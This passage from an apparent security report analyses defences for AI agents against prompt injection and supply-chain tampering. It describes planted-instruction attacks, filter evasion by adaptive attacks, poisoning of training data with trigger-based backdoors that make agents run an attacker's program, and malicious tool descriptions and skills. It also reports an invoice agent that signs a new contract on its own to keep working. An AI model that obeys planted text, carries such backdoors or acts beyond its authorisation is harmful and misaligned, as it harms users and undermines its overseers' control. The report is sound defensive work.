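One objection to least privilege is that it suits a program with one fixed job but takes away what makes a general assistant useful. People want a general assistant because they can't list in advance what they will ask of it, and one that can read only the calendar can't find a contract or rebook a flight. Hardy's experience lends this objection some support. Each time Tymshare tightened its rules on which files a program could open, the change broke other programs that had been working properly.

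Asking the user whenever the assistant needs new access is a poor solution. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. The assistant can end up with access as broad as an "Allow All" grant, and anyone who reads the record may wrongly believe that somebody considered each step.

But an assistant that can do many tasks over a month doesn't need access to everything at once. The joint guidance recommends granting privileges for each sub-task and revoking them when it ends. While the assistant looks for a flight, it needs the calendar and an airline's website, but not the contracts. Capabilities can make this less of a nuisance by letting users choose a file and grant access to it in one step. For example, a user who attaches a contract to a request also gives the assistant permission to read that contract.

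This works less well when the user doesn't know what the task requires, as in a request to find out why costs rose last quarter. If the model decides what the assistant may open, a planted instruction can influence its choice, and if the user decides, the interruptions return. An organisation could let the assistant read widely during such a task while blocking outgoing messages and payments. That would prevent most of the serious harm, but the user would have to send the resulting report themselves.

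The objection is weak for the procurement agent. Its organisation knows that the agent makes purchases, which vendors it uses and roughly how much it spends, and gave it broad access only for convenience. The objection is stronger for a personal assistant with an open-ended job, where tight limits are inconvenient. Even then, the user can give the assistant a separate payment card with a low limit. This restricts how much a thief or a hijacked assistant can spend, and nobody has to predict what the assistant will buy.

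## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Even an agent with narrow permissions has some access that an attacker could use. An email assistant, for example, has to read and send email. Defenders can make the model less likely to obey planted text, and they can limit what the agent can do if the model obeys anyway. The most dependable limits are deterministic safeguards, which are checks in ordinary code that don't depend on a language model's judgement. Microsoft (2025) uses both approaches. It marks outside text and scans it for attacks, and it blocks known routes for getting data out.

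### Making injection less likely

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, as OpenAI does with its instruction hierarchy. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on hand-written attacks may still fall for new ones, so Google trained Gemini on a much wider variety of attacks. A persistent attacker can still get past even the best-trained models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget tested.

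Developers can also mark or encode outside text in the prompt to help the model tell where that text came from. Microsoft calls this spotlighting. Unlike ASIDE, it leaves the network unchanged. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a test on GPT models in which spotlighting cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%, although the attacks were fixed in advance.

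A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads incoming text before the agent does and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four filters, against fixed attacks and attacks adapted to each defence. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI. Filters can also remove harmless text that the agent needs. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks.

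### Why the NCSC puts damage limits first

In the NCSC's advice, David C tells designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The reasoning is that, at worst, an attacker who steers the model can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A filter makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the damage, whereas code that stops the agent from paying new accounts prevents some of that damage even when an attack succeeds.

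Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, a defender who relies on training or filters has to show that the model is unlikely to obey an attacker, while one who relies on code has to show that the permitted actions are acceptable and that the code allows no others. The argument for code holds even if the attacker controls the model completely.

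David C warns against blocking text that contains known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Ma and colleagues found that planted text may not look like an instruction at all. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker can add what looks like one more task. Adapted attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

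Filters are still worth having because they leave fewer attacks for the other safeguards to handle. They can also force an attacker to make repeated attempts, which are easier to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls to help detect these attempts, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Microsoft advises designers to expect some injections to succeed and to combine both kinds of defence.

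### Rules about what an agent may combine

Before code can limit an agent, somebody has to decide what to forbid. The strictest published rule is that while a model processes a text, it should have no more privileges than the person who wrote that text. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't approve payments, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Unlike the rule on shrinking delegation, this one covers prompt injection.

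Willison has also warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond data theft. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties in one session:

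- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. It can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before gaining access to internal systems. Any injection from the web would still be in the context window, but it could no longer get the agent to send data out.

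### An email assistant under the three rules

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant whose user asks it to answer a message using information from other recent emails. If the message comes from a stranger, the assistant has to read untrusted text, search private mail and send a reply. The table applies each rule from the moment the assistant opens the stranger's message.

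| Rule | Search private mail | Send a reply | Delete a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges drop to the author's | No | No | No |
| Lethal trifecta | Yes, if it can't send anything out | Yes, if it has no private data | Not covered |
| Rule of Two | Yes, if it can't send or change anything unsupervised | Yes, if it has no private data or sensitive access; otherwise under supervision | Only under supervision, because the mailbox is private |

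All three rules bar the assistant from doing the whole job alone. They differ on deletion, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include among an attacker's likely aims, for example to hide an urgent warning. They also differ on exceptions. Meta would let the assistant send the reply once a person has approved it. The rule about the author's privileges, as David C states it, has no such exception, so a designer would have to use separate components for reading and sending.

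For a similar assistant, Meta suggests either letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. Lists of trusted people leave gaps, since an attacker may have taken over a trusted person's account. Beurer-Kellner et al. also point out that a message sent within the organisation can do harm, for example by asking a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action.

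### How CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

In 2023 Willison proposed a way to separate reading from acting, called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on this design. In an example from Willison, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

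1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. From this point the plan is fixed.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. Planted text can make it return the wrong address but can't add a step to the program.
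4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it carries a label showing that it is untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

The Dual LLM pattern lacks the labels and the policy check, so an attacker could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send a confidential document to that address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool. The decision to allow the call is therefore deterministic, although both models can still make mistakes. CaMeL's developers call the labels "capabilities", but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which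 a program holds to use a file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more exactly. The agent can follow only a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain alternatives, such as placing an order if a vendor confirms the price and alerting a manager if not. Planted text can influence which alternative the agent takes, but can't add a new one.

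### What CaMeL costs, and where its guarantee stops

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in the original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found larger losses on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which a central agent hands work to four specialised ones. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL ran significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

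Part of the loss comes from having to write the program before any data is available. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format from the output itself. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code without access to the output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Stronger models lose less, which suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But even a perfect planner would struggle with a task whose next step depends on something nobody can anticipate.

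CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, a database agent and a notification agent, with CaMeL protecting all three. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated it as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as its user's instructions. The notification agent wrote a plan that also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

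Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests adapted from AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL is its design, which blocks the route used by every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent.

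### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include CaMeL among six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table summarizes their descriptions, but some of the losses it lists are inferred from how each pattern works.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What planted text can still do |
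|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developers didn't foresee; follow-up based on results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form answers; tasks that can't be split by document | Falsify the answer about its own document |
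| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Planning based on what the text says | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives | Steps that nobody can specify in advance | Corrupt data that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that would have helped with the answer | Influence the first action, if the text was in the prompt |

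How much usefulness an agent loses under a pattern depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning first, because the user's request usually determines which actions it needs. A database agent loses more, since it can no longer check whether its results answer the question. A developer can also combine patterns, for example by having a separate model read each invoice and passing its restricted answers to a fixed program.

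### Treating the model as untrusted

In a November 2026 study, Aljumaily and colleagues compared prompts and detectors with monitors, which are programs outside the model that approve or reject each tool call. They built 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, and planted an instruction in something the agent would read. The simplest monitor checked only whether the task allowed the tool. Stronger ones also checked details such as the recipient. The strongest, a task-bound monitor, allowed only the specific actions the task needed and restricted where confidential data could go.

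They tested two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 156 attacks per defence. The table shows how often each model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
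| Text marking and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor: list of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Monitor: thorough checks on details | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor, marking and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task-bound monitor worked even though the models behind it kept proposing the actions that the attackers wanted. It also raised the smaller model's completion of ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised actions that the model proposed even without an attack. But the detector did better than the monitor on the larger model. The researchers used fixed attacks, so the test couldn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The filters that Ma and colleagues tested did badly against such attackers.

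Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeyed the attacker. It got at least one unauthorised action past the task-bound monitor in 23.1% of episodes, but never a severe one, such as changing an industrial setting. Prompts and detectors gave no protection. The simulation also predicted that a persistent attacker would always defeat a detector, but this followed from an assumption that detectors weaken with each attempt, and the results for the larger real model contradict it.

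The monitor's advantage is partly built into the study, because its policy matched the researchers' own definition of an authorised action, whereas real policies have mistakes and omissions. Deterministic checks can still be wrong, and the quality of their code mattered a great deal. Of 33 attack variants, the list of allowed tools would have admitted 27, simple checks on details 18, thorough checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

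### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A monitor controls which tool calls go ahead, but a tool that runs code can do many things in one call. A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to that code. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the software around a model doesn't provide this isolation by itself, and that a tool for running commands can bypass higher-level controls if it has unrestricted network access.

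OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a private code repository. Text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. Rules on the repository should block both changes, and the agent's permissions should let it propose a fix but not deploy it. If the agent tries to contact an outside server, limits on outgoing traffic help contain the attempt. The agent might still waste time or propose bad code, but that code would not reach customers.

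For a database agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running any generated code in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. They expect this not to make the agent less useful. The sandbox doesn't prevent the agent from leaking data in its answer, because the answer has to leave the sandbox.

Outgoing traffic needs limits even when an agent seems only to read, because a web address can itself carry data to whoever runs the site. For a travel assistant, Meta therefore recommends opening only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones the agent has put together. An email assistant is harder to contain this way because it is allowed to send email. The mail system would have to check each recipient, which follows OpenAI's advice to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

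### Lost usefulness

Agents complete fewer tasks under these designs. The loss is large with CaMeL but smaller with some other defences. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent, which limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE, which traces sensitive values back to the user, each reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Adapted attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time against either defence, whichever kind of request the user made. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

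The loss is larger on open-ended requests than the averages show. When a user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent often allowed only tools that read data. This stops the agent from doing tasks an attacker has added, but also from doing the user's own. The procurement agent would have the same problem with a vendor's registration guide.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of model can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents would still be useful. Like narrow permissions, this approach suits a purchasing agent better than a personal assistant. OpenAI also warns that staff can turn to less supervised tools when controls obstruct legitimate work. An organisation could offer a restricted agent for payments and a separate research agent with no access to private data.

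### Who writes the policies

Somebody also has to write the rules that the code enforces. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain security policies, and that approval requests can cause fatigue. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to write and is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them.

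A monitor prevents less harm when some of its rules are missing. Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random from their strongest monitor and measured the harm from a fully compromised model on a scale from 0 to 10. Average harm was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 with 80% of them and 3.21 with 60%. Other safeguards reduced the harm but couldn't replace the missing rules.

A correct rule can also fail to block an unauthorised action. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. A payment limit would not catch this, so the policy has to cover what the payment is for.

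The burden is smaller when specialists write one policy for many users. A finance department already has rules on approved vendors and spending limits that a developer can turn into code. A personal assistant has no such rules. A language model could draft a policy from each request, but it would have to do so before reading any outside text, and the policy would depend on the model having understood the request.

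### False answers through permitted actions

Even a complete policy can't stop an attacker from corrupting the content of a permitted action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the action and the recipient, but text planted in the calendar can change the message. In the November 2026 study, every attack that got past the task-bound monitor with a real model belonged to one task, in which the agent put a false statement in a pressure report it was allowed to write. Stricter checks on tool calls would not have helped, because the call was legitimate.

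Restricting what a model can output can reduce the problem. If a separate model reads each vendor's quotation and returns only a price, one vendor can't alter the figures for the others. A person can also review actions that follow from untrusted text. In simulation, this review cut the harm remaining after the task-bound monitor by 62%, but the researchers assumed how often reviewers would miss an attack rather than measuring it with real reviewers.

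For some tasks, an attacker who hijacks a restricted agent gains little more than they could by lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a planted instruction might trick a restricted model into classifying a file as an invoice, but the attacker could achieve the same by submitting an actual invoice. Similarly, a vendor who makes the procurement agent report a false price could have put that price in the quotation. The organisation can use its existing defences against dishonest vendors, such as comparing the invoice with the signed contract before it pays.

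## Supply-chain integrity of models and tools

Safeguards around an agent only work if the agent's parts are what they appear to be. Most organisations build few of these parts themselves and get models, tools and software packages from other companies, and often from strangers who publish them for free. An attacker who tampers with one of these can reach the procurement agent without writing to the vendor inbox.

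### Integrity and trustworthiness

A component has integrity if it is exactly what its maker released, and it is trustworthy if that release is safe to use. To check integrity, engineers usually compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash the maker published. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds a secret key, so users can confirm who released it.

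Hash and signature checks do not examine what a file does. They would catch a criminal's changes to an honest company's currency converter on a download site. But if a company sells the organisation a properly signed converter for the procurement agent, and has written it to copy every invoice to a competitor, both checks will pass. A buyer who sees a tool labelled "verified" needs to know whether anyone has checked more than its origin.

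### Where someone can tamper with a model

| Point of compromise | What an attacker changes | What a hash or signature catches |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text or examples that the model learns from | Nothing, because the developer releases the poisoned model as its own |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Changes after release, but not before |
| Model file | Code that runs when somebody opens the file | Changes after release, but not before |
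| Hosting service | The model that answers, or the text going in and out | Usually nothing, because the customer never receives the file |

Harmful code in a model file is the most familiar of these problems. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as ordinary malware, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, allows this. Malware scanners look for such code, and newer formats such as safetensors exclude it by storing only numbers. But a safe format doesn't help if the numbers themselves make the model behave harmfully.

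Many organisations rent a model over the internet and never see its weights. They can't compute a hash or scan the file, so they depend on the provider's security. The provider may also replace the model while keeping its name, and earlier tests may then no longer apply.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier poisoning studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, the largest models would be the hardest to poison because they train on the most text.

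In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption. The team, mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models a simple backdoor: they produced gibberish after a particular phrase, called the trigger, and wrote normally otherwise.

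A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model at the same rate as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. They taught a model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A company that fine-tunes its own model should therefore care who wrote its examples, especially if it buys them from contractors.

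The backdoor produced gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

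The experiments also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training set. Developers filter what they collect from the web, so some planted text will not reach it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much planted text remains after collection and filtering. They concluded that posting on public discussion pages is a feasible way to get text into training data, so an attacker may not need to control a website.

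### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive later training and make an agent do something harmful. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

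The trigger in some models was an unusual string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, while in others it was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of test requests on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Odd string | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
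| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The chance of success on a single try is lower than these figures. But the clean training barely affected the backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of this training and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command.

The two studies together don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' training text contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, two thousand times as many. When they used only 2,500, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests containing the odd string. That figure comes from a single training run, and they didn't test such a low rate with the ordinary trigger.

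Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in the largest commercial models because the attack succeeded more in larger models. The trend is clear across the three models they tested, but even the biggest is tiny by commercial standards. The experiment also left out a training stage on higher-quality data that commercial developers often add, and it is unknown whether that stage would weaken the backdoor.

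### Why inspecting the weights can't rule out a backdoor

An engineer can't read a model's weights line by line like a suspicious program, because they are billions of numbers, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "run this command when you see that phrase". Ordinary testing doesn't help much unless the tester happens to include the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

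Researchers have made some progress with scanners that detect backdoors in models. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Its scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of these examples, picks out phrases that might be triggers and measures how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

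*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The paper's scanner was also tested on six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies, and it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

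Microsoft's method for detecting backdoors needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model can't use it. Microsoft also warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which found phrases close in meaning to a known trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, so they would have given an investigator a good clue but no proof.

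These tests use backdoors that researchers planted, so they provide little evidence of how well a scanner would detect a backdoor that an attacker designed to evade it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) releases about 800 backdoored models to make testing more realistic. In its tests, the defender gets the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

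*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, even for someone who has all the weights. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof covers only single-layer networks. A later construction extends to language models, but it depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

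Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. They compare clean and backdoored networks by total variation distance, the measure that Pant and colleagues used for trusted and untrusted text. In their construction, it is at most roughly

TV ≈ √(m/n)

where the network's first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, leaving out some slower-growing factors. If the distance were 0.01, the best possible judge would be wrong 49.5% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. More computing power would not help.

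The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, which ordinary language models don't have. Its backdoor also differs from a hidden command, because it lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The proof therefore doesn't establish that anyone can hide a command in a commercial language model. For now, the missed detections and the narrow range of backdoors tested are better reasons not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee.

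### What is new about tools

Criminals published malicious software packages long before agents existed, but an agent's tools also come with text for the model to read. A tool on an MCP server has a description of what it does. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with small programs attached, that teaches an agent a task such as filling in a spreadsheet. MCP tools often run on someone else's server, whereas skills run on the user's computer, usually with all the user's privileges.

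A malicious tool description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, because the prompt usually includes the description of every available tool. For instance, the description could give false advice about how to use a different tool. This is a problem even for CaMeL, whose guarantee holds only if the tool descriptions are truthful.

A tool's description can also mislead an agent without containing instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They recommend a standard format without persuasive language, which would stop a seller from getting its converter chosen by calling it "the most accurate". A hidden instruction could still fit the format, so someone also has to read the descriptions.

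The agencies also warn of tool squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one or a similar name. This also deceives people choosing ordinary software, but when an agent picks the tool, there may be no person looking at the name.

Tools can also change after approval. If a tool runs on its maker's server, the maker can alter it without changing anything on the customer's computer. MCP also lets a server announce a new list of tools during a session. The organisation could store a hash of each tool's description and suspend the tool if the description changes, but this wouldn't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stayed the same.

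Finally, agents may fetch software that nobody asked for. A coding agent that finds a package missing may install it, and if it gets the name slightly wrong, it may install something a squatter has published under that name. The agencies note that loading packages while running exposes agents to more untrusted code. A reviewer who approves an agent before it runs can't check packages that it first downloads later.

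### Amazon Q, Postmark and ClawHub

In July 2025, someone altered Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor, adding instructions for the coding assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to change the extension's public source code. Amazon then released the altered version, so checking that the extension came from Amazon would not have revealed the tampering. A mistake in the malicious code stopped it from running, and Amazon issued a clean version.

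In September 2025, a malicious MCP server was found in npm, a public library of software packages. It used the name of Postmark, an email service for companies, which said it had nothing to do with the package. An impostor had published 15 versions that worked as expected, then added code to the sixteenth that secretly copied each email to an outside address. Someone who inspected an early version would have found nothing wrong, and automatic updates would have delivered the malicious one.

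The largest of these cases concerns ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent in the Australian gym case. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them, a harmless-looking task came with a fake requirement that the user or the agent first install other software. An agent with permission to install software could therefore infect the computer while trying to complete the task.

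Most of these skills came from a few large campaigns with aims familiar from older malicious packages, such as stealing passwords. The ClawHub campaigns could rely on known kinds of attack because the marketplace let strangers publish skills and users installed them.

### How common malicious skills are

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The registries removed all 157.

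One skill was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another secretly copied the user's emails to an attacker, much as the fake Postmark server did. Across the 157 skills, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the main instruction file and 8.5% were in program code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

The 0.16% figure is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, which didn't activate during the 60-second test. They don't count these as malicious. If all of them were, the rate would rise to about 4%, which still excludes any skill the pattern search missed.

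Other estimates are much higher, partly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Share of skills | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with potentially risky patterns, in an earlier scan | 26.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skills that Cisco's scanner rated critical | 10.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour, in two registries | 0.16% | Liu and colleagues |
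| Malicious skills on ClawHub, by Cisco's count | Roughly 20% | *SKILLLITE* |

The higher figures for risky patterns include many legitimate skills. A password manager, for example, looks suspicious because it has to read passwords. Liu and colleagues found that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best method that only inspected files were malicious.

The ClawHub figure, by contrast, counts malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) takes it from Cisco, which found more than 800. That number implies a marketplace of only about 4,000 skills, where a few busy attackers could account for a large share. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. These percentages therefore depend heavily on how many copies a few people uploaded, and they don't measure how often users installed the skills.

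A skill can be dangerous even if its maker is not malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, which concluded that a skill with harmless content is still risky if it grants too much authority. It also cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills could be configured in some way that led to a malicious action, although that is a looser standard than being dangerous when first installed. An organisation that checks only whether a skill's maker is malicious will overlook the access the skill grants.

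### Registries and allow lists

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend verifying that every outside component comes from a trusted source, and keeping a trusted registry of these components. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools, and somebody should check these versions regularly. If the procurement agent can load tools only from the organisation's registry, it cannot load a tool that a squatter has published elsewhere under a similar name.

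Listing a tool in a public registry doesn't provide this protection. The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied collect skills from public code repositories and don't vet them. An organisation that wants a trusted registry has to examine each entry itself or pay somebody to do it. The reviewer needs to read the written instructions and test what the tool does, but a tool whose malicious behaviour starts only after a week may still pass.

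Approving specific versions would have protected users from the malicious sixteenth Postmark version if they had approved only earlier ones. But the agencies also want components kept up to date, because old versions often have known flaws. An organisation could install urgent security fixes straight away and delay other updates for a few days to give researchers time to discover a bad release. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because the customer can't choose the version.

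### Signatures and build records

A signature would have helped with the fake Postmark server only if the user had checked whose it was, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own key. In the Amazon case, Amazon released the bad version itself, so checking its signature would not have helped.

A build record covers an earlier stage by identifying the source code and build service that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for such records. At its higher levels, the build service signs the record and keeps builds separate, which makes it hard for a developer to forge the record. A buyer can then detect a program that somebody built on a laptop from secretly altered code.

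Checking build records would probably not have exposed the Amazon Q attack, because the attacker had altered the official source code and the record would have correctly named Amazon's repository. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have been more useful. Build records are also of limited use for skills, because skills are mostly text, which doesn't go through a build.

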